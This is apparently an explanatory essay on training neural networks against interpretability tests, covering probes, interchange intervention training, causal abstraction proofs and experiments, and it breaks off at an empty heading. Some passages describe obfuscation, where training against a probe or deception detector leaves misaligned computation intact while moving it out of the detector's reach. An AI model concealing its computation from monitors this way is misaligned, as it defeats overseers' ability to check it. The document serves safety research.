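# Training neural networks to pass interpretability tests: real structure or a gamed test

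## What it means to train on an interpretability test

Interpretability research studies how a neural network reaches its answers by examining what happens inside it. Much of this work consists of tests. Some check whether the network contains a given piece of information. Others change the network's internal state and check whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. Researchers usually run these tests after the network has been trained, but because a test yields a score that training can raise, they can also train a network to pass. The network may then work as the explanation describes, or it may only have become good at the test, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

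### Activations, losses and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a new list. The numbers produced along the way for a given input are the network's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens, and it has one list of activations for each token at each layer.

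Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what its builders want. The computer works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss (the gradient gives these directions), makes the changes, and repeats with new examples. Most losses compare the network's output with a correct answer, but a loss can also include terms that depend on the network's activations. Any weight change that lowers the total counts as progress, whatever else it does to the network.

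A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. Suppose a network answers questions about prices, and someone wants to know whether it represents that an amount is below a limit. They run the network on many questions, record the activations at one layer, label each record "below" or "not below", and fit the classifier to the labels. If the classifier does well on new questions, the information is present at that layer. But this does not guarantee that the information plays any part in producing the network's output, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) identify as the basic limit of probes in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.

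### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with a simple task. They told a language model to say yes if an item's price was between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. With that range, the right answer is yes for 3.50 dollars and no for 9.50.

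A network might do this by checking whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answering yes if both checks succeed. Written out with a named variable for each check, this explanation is a high-level model, which is a small causal model of how the network is supposed to compute its answer. Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. One of them checks whether the amount is within half the width of the range (3.625 dollars here) of the midpoint between the limits (4.925 dollars). This always gives the same answer as the two checks, so correct answers alone cannot show which procedure the network follows.

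To test the two-check model, a researcher must first say where in the network each check is supposed to happen. An alignment map does this by assigning each high-level variable to a part of the network, which may be a group of neurons, a slice of a layer, or a subspace, meaning a set of weighted sums of the activations in a layer.

The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. In this example, the base is the question above with an amount of 9.50 dollars. The lower check succeeds and the upper check fails, so the answer is no. The source is a question with limits of 4.00 and 9.00 dollars and an amount of 2.00 dollars. Its lower check fails and its upper check succeeds, so the answer is also no. The intervention runs the high-level model on the base but gives the upper check the value it takes on the source. Both checks then succeed, and the answer becomes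 yes.

To perform the same operation on the network, we run it on the source and record the activations in the part that the map assigns to the upper check. We then run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded activations, and let the later layers continue. If the explanation and the map are both right, the network should output "yes", even though it outputs "no" for each question on its own. If that part held the final answer instead of the upper check, the swap would replace one "no" with another and leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition, which applies to any causal model with inputs and outputs, including both the network and the high-level model.

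Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives a score, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a high-level model $H$, a network $N$, a variable $V$ and an alignment map $\Pi$, with $X$ the set of inputs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{IntInv}(H,b,s,V)=\text{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\,\big]$$

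where IntInv stands for the output on base $b$ with the named part set to its value on source $s$, and the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When the score is 1 over all pairs, matched interventions always have matching effects, and the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice researchers estimate the score from a random sample of pairs.

### Measuring, choosing and training

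The simplest use of such a test is to measure a finished network. Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that other people had trained. They searched for the alignment map that gave each explanation its best score. The two-check model's IIA was at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, which was 85 percent. The midpoint model's IIA reached about 72 percent at most, compared with roughly 60 percent for a random map. This procedure also involves optimisation, and a permissive enough search could give an explanation a higher score than it deserves. But the search changed only the map and left Alpaca's weights alone, so the score at least describes a network that nobody had trained to produce it.

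A test can also help developers choose between networks. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a statement of aims by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes ordinary AI development as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again. If an interpretability test were one of the evaluations, developers would keep or discard a network because of the result, even though the network was not trained on the test.

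The remaining way to use an interpretability test is as a loss or a reward. Training with a probe adds the probe's reading to the loss and changes the network's weights to move the reading in the desired direction. Training with an intervention test performs swaps and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the high-level model's. Geiger and colleagues call this interchange intervention training (IIT). In reinforcement learning, which makes a network's highly rewarded attempts more likely, a probe's reading can be part of the reward.

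*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that training on a test differs in kind from using the test to choose among trained systems. In its example of choosing, 10 percent of the AI systems a developer produces are aligned, meaning that they have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90 percent of the aligned systems and 10 percent of the others, so out of 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who keeps training new systems until one passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one.

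Now suppose the developer puts the test into the loss, and that a small change in weights would let any misaligned system that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training will probably make that change. Nearly every system then passes, and the chance of an aligned system is back at about 10 percent. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Stopping strangers in the street works well enough, but if a poster shows the sentence and the prize money, anyone can look up the translation before they arrive.

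The 50 percent follows from the setup. The 10 percent does not, as the post acknowledges, because it depends on the path training takes and on the stipulation that the test is easy to get around. Using the test only to choose among systems also has limits. If only 1 percent of systems are aligned and they pass just twice as often as the rest, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. A developer who lets past scores guide each new attempt can also overfit to the test, though according to the post this is much less of a problem in practice than it is with training.

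A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can change two things at once. Bayes' rule in odds form separates them:

$$\text{odds of a good network, given a pass} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\text{odds of a good network}$$

In the example above, choosing a network that passes the test gives odds of 9 × 1/9, or 1 to 1, that it is good. Suppose instead that training on the test made every network pass, so that the first factor fell to 1, but also made two networks in three good. The odds would improve to 2 to 1, but the developer could not learn this from the test, which would be worthless because good and bad networks would pass equally often. The figures for training are invented, and whether anything like them occurs is an empirical question.

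People still want to train on such tests, for several reasons. A network that solves a task by the intended steps should keep solving it when inputs no longer resemble the training examples, and this better generalisation was a main aim of Geiger and colleagues. Researchers also need networks whose inner structure they already know, because a method for discovering mechanisms is hard to trust until it has found one that someone built in. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small networks trained for this purpose. Finally, ordinary training grades only a network's outputs, so it gives little control over how the network produces them. Goodfire's essay describes a wide range of options between accepting any procedure that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand, and proposes using interpretability tools to make those options available.

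### Goodhart's law

The general worry about turning a test into a training target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once policymakers rely on them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

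*Embedded Agency* (2019), following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly due to error. In the extremal form, strong optimisation reaches a region where the two no longer correlate at all, often with no warning while the optimisation was weak. The causal form fits probes best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length: if informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but making answers longer does not make them better. Similarly, a probe's reading can correlate with a computation without being part of it, and training can then change the reading without changing the computation. In the adversarial form, the trained system itself manipulates the measure.

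An interchange intervention is less vulnerable to the causal form of the problem because it tests how a part of the network affects the output, but it tests only the swaps actually performed.

The popular version of Goodhart's law is also overstated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. They find that when both have light tails, so that extreme values are very rare, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. Nobody can determine the tail from a network's training score, though, so these theorems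 identify a risk for interpretability tests, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

### What a trained network might have learned

Training on interventions uses only a sample of the possible ones. The training intervention distribution consists of the inputs, the sites in the network and the kinds of intervention that training draws on. Even the price task has too many possible interventions to train on them all. Wu and colleagues used amounts from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars and ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide, which, counted in cents, allows about 250 million questions and some 6 × 10¹⁶ ordered pairs of base and source. A trained network may therefore satisfy the high-level model only on the training intervention distribution. Finding out whether it also does so beyond that distribution requires a held-out intervention test, which uses inputs, values, sites or kinds of intervention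 that training never included.

In the best case, training changes the computation as intended. A network trained on the two-check model makes two checks in the places the map assigns to them, and a swap has the predicted effect even for a range or an amount absent from training.

The computation may also have changed only where it was tested, so that swaps work for the ranges used in training and fail for others. Geiger and colleagues report a case of this in a handwritten-digit task whose test set contained combinations kept out of training. With one stripped-down variant of their method, the network reached an IIA of about 99 percent on the training data and 17 percent on the test data. A network with no intervention training scored about 89 and 21 percent, so the variant improved IIA only on the training data.

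A network may also pass because the information moved to where the test does not reach. For example, it may stop encoding a fact in the pattern that a probe reads and encode it in another pattern that later layers still use. This is a form of obfuscation, a change that lowers a detector's reading while the detected computation or behaviour remains. Goodfire, which favours training with interpretability tools, acknowledges that naive training against a probe has this result. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studies training against deception detectors, distinguishes models that stay honest from models that obfuscate in one of two ways. Gupta and colleagues point out that intervention tests have a similar problem, because parts of the network outside the alignment map can do some of the computation even when every swap in the mapped parts gives the expected result.

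Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch a computation that changed only on the tested inputs, but it can miss information that has moved, because a test at the same site may still pass. Detecting the move requires testing elsewhere in the network. For probes, the result can depend on whether the probe is frozen, meaning fixed before the network was trained on it, or fresh, meaning fitted to the network's activations afterwards. If a fresh probe detects the concept but the frozen one doesn't, the information has moved. If neither probe detects it, the network may have dropped the concept or may encode it in a form that this type of probe cannot read.

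## What a passed intervention test proves

When Geiger and colleagues introduced IIT, they proved that if a network's loss on the intervention test is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof is sound, but its conditions are strict, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show what can go wrong when they don't hold.

### The loss and the proof

As in the formula for IIA, $\text{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)$ is the output of model $M$ on base $b$ with $V$ set to the value it takes on source $s$. The high-level model $H$ outputs an answer such as "yes", while the network $N$ outputs numbers, so a function $\kappa$ converts those numbers into an answer, usually the one to which $N$ gives the highest probability.

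The IIT loss adds up the disagreement over pairs of inputs:

$$\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(H,b,s,V),\;\text{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

Each term of the loss uses the output of $H$ after a swap as the label for the output of $N$ after the corresponding swap. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the term is the ordinary training loss on that input. A network that passes on every pair therefore answers every input correctly. When the base and the source differ, the gradient runs back from the output to the swapped part and then into both runs, so the layers below that part receive one correction from the base and another from the source.

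The proof needs two properties of the loss function: it is never negative, and it is zero only when the network's translated output equals the high-level model's. A sum of non-negative terms can be zero only if every term is zero. So if the total is zero, then for every $b$ and $s$

$$\text{IntInv}(H,b,s,V)=\kappa\big(\text{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

which is exactly the condition that Geiger and colleagues use to define causal abstraction, and it means that the IIA is 1. The converse fails, because the condition requires only that the network's top answer be right after each swap. A network can satisfy it while being barely more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one, and its loss is then well above zero.

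### What the guarantee assumes

Cross-entropy, the usual loss function and the one Geiger and colleagues use in their experiments, can't reach exactly zero. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so it is zero only if that probability is exactly 1. But the loss doesn't have to be zero to rule out failures. If the network's top answer for a pair is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so that pair alone adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. A total loss below 0.69 therefore means that no pair failed. An average loss is much less informative. If the average is 0.01, up to 1.4 percent of the pairs may fail, and the average doesn't show which ones.

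The sum must also run over every pair. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. Their high-level model first adds $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's first sum with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They conclude that the high-level model is an abstraction of the network if all such swaps succeed, both for the first sum and for the variable that holds $z$. Even this small task has 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs for each variable. The average loss alone could rule out a single failure among a million pairs only if it were below 0.0000007.

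The guarantee also holds only for the alignment map that the researchers choose before training. Zero loss proves that the mapped part plays the role of $V$, but the network may also represent $V$ elsewhere, and parts outside the map may still contribute to its computation.

Finally, the loss above covers only one variable. For a high-level model with several, Geiger and colleagues use a separate loss for each and marginalise the other variables, which means removing them from $H$ and computing whatever depended on them directly from the inputs. In their handwritten-digit task, each input has four digits, and the top-left one determines which of the other three is the answer. The high-level model has a variable for each digit, so zero loss proves four statements, one per digit. None of them covers an intervention that replaces two digits with digits from two different sources. A network with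 a spare copy of its input could pass every test that swaps one digit and still give wrong answers whenever two mapped parts differed from the copy.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "$p$ and $q$", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=0.45p+0.05q,\qquad h_2=0.05p+0.5q,\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2-1$$

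The network's answer is "true" if its output is positive. In the high-level model, $V_1$ holds $p$, $V_2$ holds $q$, and the answer is true when both $p$ and $q$ are true. The map assigns $V_1$ to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$. The table gives the activations for all four inputs before and after one step of IIT.

| $p$, $q$ | $h_1$ before | $h_2$ before | Output before | $h_1$ after | $h_2$ after | Output after |
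|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5512 | −0.33 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.5012 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| true, true | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5512 | 0.6012 | 0.23 |

The network answers all four inputs correctly from the start. We can test its structure by replacing $h_1$ on the base input (false, true) with its value on the source input (true, false). The high-level model then has $V_1$ true from the source and $V_2$ true from the base, so its answer is "true". The network has $h_1$ = 0.45 and $h_2$ = 0.5, which gives an output of −0.05 and the answer "false".

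This happens because $h_1$ also responds slightly to $q$, and $h_2$ to $p$, a dependence the high-level model doesn't have. When both inputs are true, the hidden neurons add up to 1.05, and 0.1 of that comes from the two small weights of 0.05. Without that 0.1, the sum would be 0.95, which is too low for the network to get "true and true" right. The swap removes both contributions.

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 interventions. The network can go wrong only in the eight where the high-level model's answer is "true". These eight produce four different combinations of activations, each occurring twice, once by swapping $h_1$ and once by swapping $h_2$.

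| $h_1$ comes from | $h_2$ comes from | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, false | false, true | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| true, false | true, true | 0 | 0.18 |
| true, true | false, true | 0 | 0.18 |
| true, true | true, true | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Before training, the first three rows fail, which makes six failures and an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25 percent. Four of the six are ties at exactly zero, which Geiger and colleagues count as "false". Counting them as "true" would raise the score to 93.75 percent.

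A score of 81 percent is only six points higher than a network would get by always answering "false". The original network gives the right answer in only two of the eight interventions where that answer is "true", and in both of them the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. It fails the other six, which are all the real swaps that should end in "true". Because IIA is an average, it can be high even when the network fails every swap that matters, if many of the other swaps have the same easy answer. The choice of pairs therefore matters. In the language task of the same paper, Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each base and tried to ensure that ten of them would give "impactful" interventions.

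### What one training step repairs

Geiger and colleagues then train the network on one intervention, whose result should be "true". After a single update, the network is

$$h_1=0.5012p+0.05q,\qquad h_2=0.05p+0.5512q$$

$$\text{output}=1.0231h_1+1.0256h_2-0.9488$$

All 32 interventions now succeed, so the IIA is 100 percent, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs are unchanged. The loss is still far from zero. In the first row of the second table the output is only 0.13, which the standard logistic function converts to a probability of about 53 percent for "true". The high-level model is nevertheless an abstraction of this network, so the example also shows why the converse of the guarantee fails.

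The result still depends on the map. Assigning $V_1$ to $h_2$ and $V_2$ to $h_1$ lowers the updated network's IIA to 62.5 percent, although its weights are the same.

A linear probe would have missed both the fault and the repair. Before the update, $h_1$ is at most 0.05 when $p$ is false and at least 0.45 when $p$ is true. Afterwards, these bounds are 0.05 and 0.5012. A probe that checks whether $h_1$ is above 0.25 therefore identifies $p$ perfectly in both networks, and the same threshold on $h_2$ identifies $q$. The fault was in how the later computation combined the two neurons, which a probe on either neuron doesn't test. This differs from researchers' usual objection to probes, that the network may not use the information they find, because this network does use $p$ and gets most of it from $h_1$.

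The update leaves the weight of $q$ in $h_1$ at 0.05, so $h_1$ still has a different value for each of the four inputs, and anyone who knows that value exactly can work out $q$ as well as $p$. The new numbers match a step on the swap in the first row, where $h_1$ comes from an input with $q$ = 0. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and the step could not have changed it. The step did make the other weights large enough for the network to work without the leaked information about $q$.

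A perfect IIA therefore allows the mapped part to hold information besides its variable, as long as that information never changes the answer in the tested swaps. In the 2021 paper's addition example, Geiger and colleagues had already allowed the place that holds $x+y$ to correlate with $z$, provided the information about $z$ has no causal role there. In the updated network, the leftover information does shift the output by about 0.05, but never enough to change the answer. A passed intervention test can't assure a developer that a part of the network contains no trace of some fact.

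### Activations that no input produces

Every failure in the original network occurs in a combination of activations that none of the four inputs produces, so ordinary testing on all four could not have found any of them. Interchange interventions can produce such combinations, but they only give each swapped part activations that it has on some real input.

The standard definition of abstraction requires more. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines constructive abstraction by dividing the detailed model's variables into groups, one for each high-level variable, with some possibly left over. Each group has a value map, a rule that turns any state of the group into a value of the high-level variable. In one of the paper's examples, 99 people vote in three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Every pattern of 33 votes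 has a total, including patterns that would never occur in a real campaign. Setting a group's votes to any of these patterns must affect the result in the same way as setting the matching total in the high-level model.

For a neural network, the analogous requirement would cover every number that a neuron could be set to. Interchange interventions give no information about most of these numbers. *Causal Abstraction* builds the value map from the network's runs. If an input puts the part mapped to $V$ in some state, that state stands for the value $V$ has on that input. States that no input produces get no value. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the resulting relation interchange abstraction and show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to the states that real inputs produce in each part. This relation requires success even when several variables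 are swapped at once, each from its own source, so it is stricter than the IIT loss for single variables.

The updated network shows that the restriction matters. None of the four inputs sets $h_1$ to 0.35. If we set it to that value, the output is about 0.03 on the base (true, true), which gives the answer "true", and about −0.03 on the base (false, true), which gives "false". In the high-level model, these two bases must give the same answer once $V_1$ is fixed, because $q$ is true in both. So $h_1$ = 0.35 can't stand for either "true" or "false". The same problem arises between about 0.325 and 0.375, and also above about 0.88, where the answer can be "true" even though $q$ is false. Although the network passes all 32 interchange interventions, no value map covers every possible activation of $h_1$.

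This also explains an apparent disagreement about terms. Geiger and colleagues describe the relation that IIT guarantees as constructive abstraction in the sense of Beckers and Halpern, while Lorenz and Tull treat the interchange version as weaker. Beckers and Halpern require value maps to cover every state, so a perfect IIA is not enough to establish constructive abstraction by their definition. *Causal Abstraction* explicitly drops that requirement.

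Whether the gap matters depends on how the network will be used. Someone who only wants to explain its behaviour on the four inputs can ignore $h_1$ = 0.35. The gap matters more if someone plans to change activations directly, for instance by adding a fixed amount to a neuron to steer the network's answers, because this can produce values that none of the four inputs produces. New inputs can also produce such values. If the network received $p$ = 0.7 and $q$ = 0, perhaps from a noisy sensor, $h_1$ would be 0.35. Whether "no input produces" an activation therefore depends on which inputs are considered, and most networks are tested on only a small fraction of the inputs they will receive.

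### Having a structure as satisfying counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues hold that a network that passes every possible intervention test for a high-level model really does work as that model describes. They take an interventionist view of causation, citing the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On this view, having a causal structure means satisfying a set of counterfactual statements about interventions, such as "if $V_1$ had been true while $q$ stayed as it was, the answer would have been true". If a network satisfies all the statements that belong to a high-level model, there is no further fact about that model's structure that the network could lack.

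On this view, whether a network's structure is real depends only on which counterfactuals hold now, so a network trained to pass is no less genuine than one that developed the structure by itself. A network has gamed the test if it satisfies the counterfactuals that somebody checked but violates others that belong to the same high-level model. An intervention can confirm or refute a claim of gaming in this sense, which makes it more useful than a general suspicion that the structure isn't real.

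Two networks can satisfy the same counterfactuals by different means, and how much this matters depends on the high-level model. The model for the digit task treats recognising a digit as a single step, so a network that matched it perfectly could recognise digits in any way. To distinguish such networks, a researcher can write a more detailed high-level model with variables for the intermediate steps, and the networks will then differ on some counterfactual. Lorenz and Tull also address this concern by defining a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each mechanism of the high-level model must correspond to a particular part of the low-level one.

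I find the interventionist view hard to avoid for networks, where researchers can perform any intervention they like.

In practice, nobody can check all the counterfactuals of a large network, and very different structures can pass a partial check.

Beckers and Halpern show that very different models can match when few interventions are permitted. In one example, the variable $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in the first model, but the two variables are unrelated in the second. If the only permitted interventions are setting $X_1$ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, each model counts as a transformation of the other under an earlier definition from the literature. This example depends on the freedom to choose which interventions correspond, and a fixed alignment map removes that freedom. But they also give a more basic case, in which two completely unrelated models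 can match because there is only one input and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. To prevent such matches, they require the models to match for every intervention on the high-level model.

Training on interventions never meets that requirement for a task of realistic size, so researchers measure an average over a chosen set of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* defines IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions. It also mentions using the largest disagreement instead of the average, in which case one bad swap would be enough to make the score bad. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), a paper on finding alignment maps, says that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs evaluated but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

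If the test uses the same pairs as IIT, the score gives little evidence about other pairs, because a network that satisfies only the trained counterfactuals scores as well as one that satisfies them all. New pairs from the same distribution give a fair estimate for that distribution only, apart from sampling error. Whether the remaining counterfactuals hold depends on how the network generalises, which the proof does not address.

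## Experiments comparing intervention training with probe training

The first evidence on how such networks generalise comes from the 2022 paper that introduced IIT. Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with ordinary training, training on extra examples and training on probes, across three tasks. The comparison with probes is the most informative because both methods use the same high-level model and the same alignment map. IIT's target is causal (the effect of a swap), while the probe method's target is correlational (the accuracy of a classifier that reads the variable from the mapped part).

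### The probe loss

Geiger and colleagues call the probe method multi-task training, because the network learns to predict the high-level variables alongside its main task. They train the probes and the network together, so the probes' errors change the network's weights too. If $\text{GetVals}(M,x,V)$ is the value that $V$ takes in model $M$ on input $x$, the probe loss is

$$\sum_{x\,\in X}\;\sum_{V}\text{Loss}\big(P_V(\text{GetVals}(N,x,\Pi(V))),\;\text{GetVals}(H,x,V)\big)$$

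where $P_V$ is a linear classifier for the variable $V$. Training adds this to the ordinary loss on the network's answers.

The probe's prediction doesn't depend on the layers between the mapped part and the output, so the gradient of the probe loss with respect to their weights is zero. The ordinary loss trains these layers, but only to produce correct answers. IIT computes its loss from the output, so its gradient reaches these layers too.

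Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, $h_3=p$, to the small network for "$p$ and $q$", set its output weight to zero, and map $V_1$ to it. A probe on $h_3$ reads $p$ perfectly, and the network still answers all four inputs correctly. But swapping $h_3$ never changes the output, so the network fails four of the 16 interventions on $V_1$, those in which $q$ is true in the base and $p$ differs between base and source. Its IIA is therefore 75 percent. IIT would penalise those four failures and change the zero weight, while the probe loss would not change it.

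The same gap appears in networks trained without a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the image patches that show the objects changes the network's answer, although probes recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the activations for those patches, but replacing them no longer affects the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on amnesic probing, in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured how the network's behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the task depended on it. One reason, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can retain information from earlier processing that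 no later layer uses.

A probe loss may still lead a network to use a variable. The loss makes a clean version of the variable available to the later layers, which may then learn to use it through ordinary training. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### Handwritten digits

The first task, MNIST-PVR, uses handwritten digits. The top-left digit, called the pointer, selects the top-right digit if it is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The network is ResNet18, a standard image network. Geiger and colleagues took the activations after an early step that shrinks the image, cut them into four quadrants, and mapped each digit's variable to the quadrant that matches the digit's position in the image.

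The training set left out certain combinations of digit and position. The digits 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right; 4, 5 and 6 never appeared at the bottom left; and 0, 7, 8 and 9 never appeared at the bottom right. The test set measures whether the network can handle these digits in positions where it has not seen them.

IIT in this task included swaps between positions. For example, the activations for a top-left digit could replace those in the top-right quadrant. Data augmentation (training on modified examples) instead pasted a random quadrant of one image into a random quadrant of another and used the high-level model to label the result. The table gives behaviour (the percentage of ordinary inputs answered correctly) and IIA, also in percent.

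| Training | Behaviour, training data | Behaviour, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Probe loss | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and probe loss | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

The network trained with the probe loss and the standard network both score zero on the test data. This is worse than guessing among ten digits, which suggests that both networks learned the gaps in the training set as if they were rules, such as never answering 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer selects the top right.

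The table doesn't support crediting IIT's success on the test data to its causal target. Both IIT and data augmentation gave the network labelled examples of digits in the missing positions, IIT by moving activations and data augmentation by moving pieces of images. Standard training and the probe loss gave it no such examples. IIT without swaps between positions also fails on the test data, so a causal target alone was not enough.

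The comparison is fairer on the training data, where no combination is missing. The probe loss raised IIA by about half a point, from 88.80 to 89.35 percent, while IIT raised it to 99.00. Training the quadrants to be readable therefore had almost no effect on how the later layers used them. This fits the argument from the gradient, but Geiger and colleagues report only behaviour and IIA for these networks, not the accuracy of the classifiers, so we can't tell how much more readable the digits became.

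IIT also has an advantage on this measure, because IIA scores what IIT trains. Behaviour on the test data is a more independent outcome, on which data augmentation came within about three points of IIT.

Augmentation probably did so well because the mapped parts are early in the network, where the activations in a quadrant depend mostly on the same quadrant of the image. Geiger and colleagues attribute the standard network's high IIA on training data to this property of image networks. Swapping a quadrant of activations is therefore much like swapping a piece of the image, so a network trained on pasted images can pass the internal test without any training on internal swaps. A high IIA here shows that the network treats the four digits as separate, interchangeable pieces. It is weaker evidence of how the later layers use the pointer to choose among them. Mapping the variables to layers nearer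 the output did not work.

Adding the probe loss to IIT reduced behavioural test error by about a third, from 6.07 to 3.99 percent. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs for this task, so some of that improvement could be due to chance.

### Commands in a grid world

In the second task, ReaSCAN, the network receives a written command such as "walk to the small yellow cylinder" and a grid of objects, and must produce the sequence of actions that carries out the command. The high-level model reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target in the grid, works out its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent, and lists the actions.

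The network combines an image network for the grid with two LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. One LSTM reads the command and the other writes the actions. Geiger and colleagues mapped size, colour and shape each to its own block of 25 numbers in the activations at the noun. They mapped each of the two distances to one half of the 100 numbers in the second LSTM's initial state. The probe loss used one linear classifier for each of these five variables.

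They again kept some combinations out of training. For the novel-colour test, the network saw more than 6,000 commands about yellow circles and as many about red squares, but none about yellow squares. For the novel-size test, it saw big cylinders and small squares, but no small cylinders. An answer counts as correct only if the whole action sequence is right. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs, with the spread in brackets.

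| Training | Behaviour, novel colour | Behaviour, novel size | IIA, novel colour | IIA, novel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 (6.31) | 41.67 (6.24) | 44.26 (2.76) | 35.57 (2.64) |
| Probe loss | 76.91 (5.02) | 39.46 (7.68) | 68.42 (0.20) | 45.83 (2.45) |
| IIT | 74.12 (6.00) | 65.65 (4.26) | 70.63 (9.33) | 65.18 (2.84) |
| IIT and probe loss | 80.37 (0.88) | 74.84 (0.04) | 70.73 (6.86) | 75.34 (0.91) |

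On novel colours, the probe loss did slightly better than IIT on behaviour, 76.91 against 74.12 percent. The difference is smaller than the spread of either method, so three runs are not enough to establish which is better. Both clearly beat standard training, and the probe loss also raised IIA by 24 points, almost as much as IIT did. The later layers evidently came to use the mapped parts much more as the high-level model describes, even though the probe loss did not train those layers. A probe loss can therefore change what a network computes, though it is not guaranteed to.

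The novel-size results are much less favourable to the probe loss, which barely changed behavioural performance and raised IIA by 10 points. IIT raised behavioural performance by 24 points and IIA by nearly 30. Geiger and colleagues don't explain the contrast between the two splits, but separate training runs can't be the reason, because they tested the same trained networks on both. Every method did much worse on two harder splits, one that withheld a direction and one that withheld longer action sequences.

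As in the digit task, IIT may also have benefited from examples that the other methods lacked. Suppose the base command is to find a red square and the source command is to find a yellow circle. Swapping in the source's colour changes the high-level model's target to a yellow square. If the base's grid contains one, the network is trained on a combination that appears in no training command. The probe loss provides no such examples, which makes its result on novel colours more impressive.

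Using both losses gave the best behaviour on both splits. A likely explanation is that the probe loss makes the variable easy to read at the mapped site, while IIT makes the later layers depend on that site. The experiments measured only the combined effect, so they did not test this explanation. On novel colours, the combination had almost the same IIA as IIT alone, so at least in that case it improved behaviour without measurably improving the mapped structure.

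### Relations between sentences

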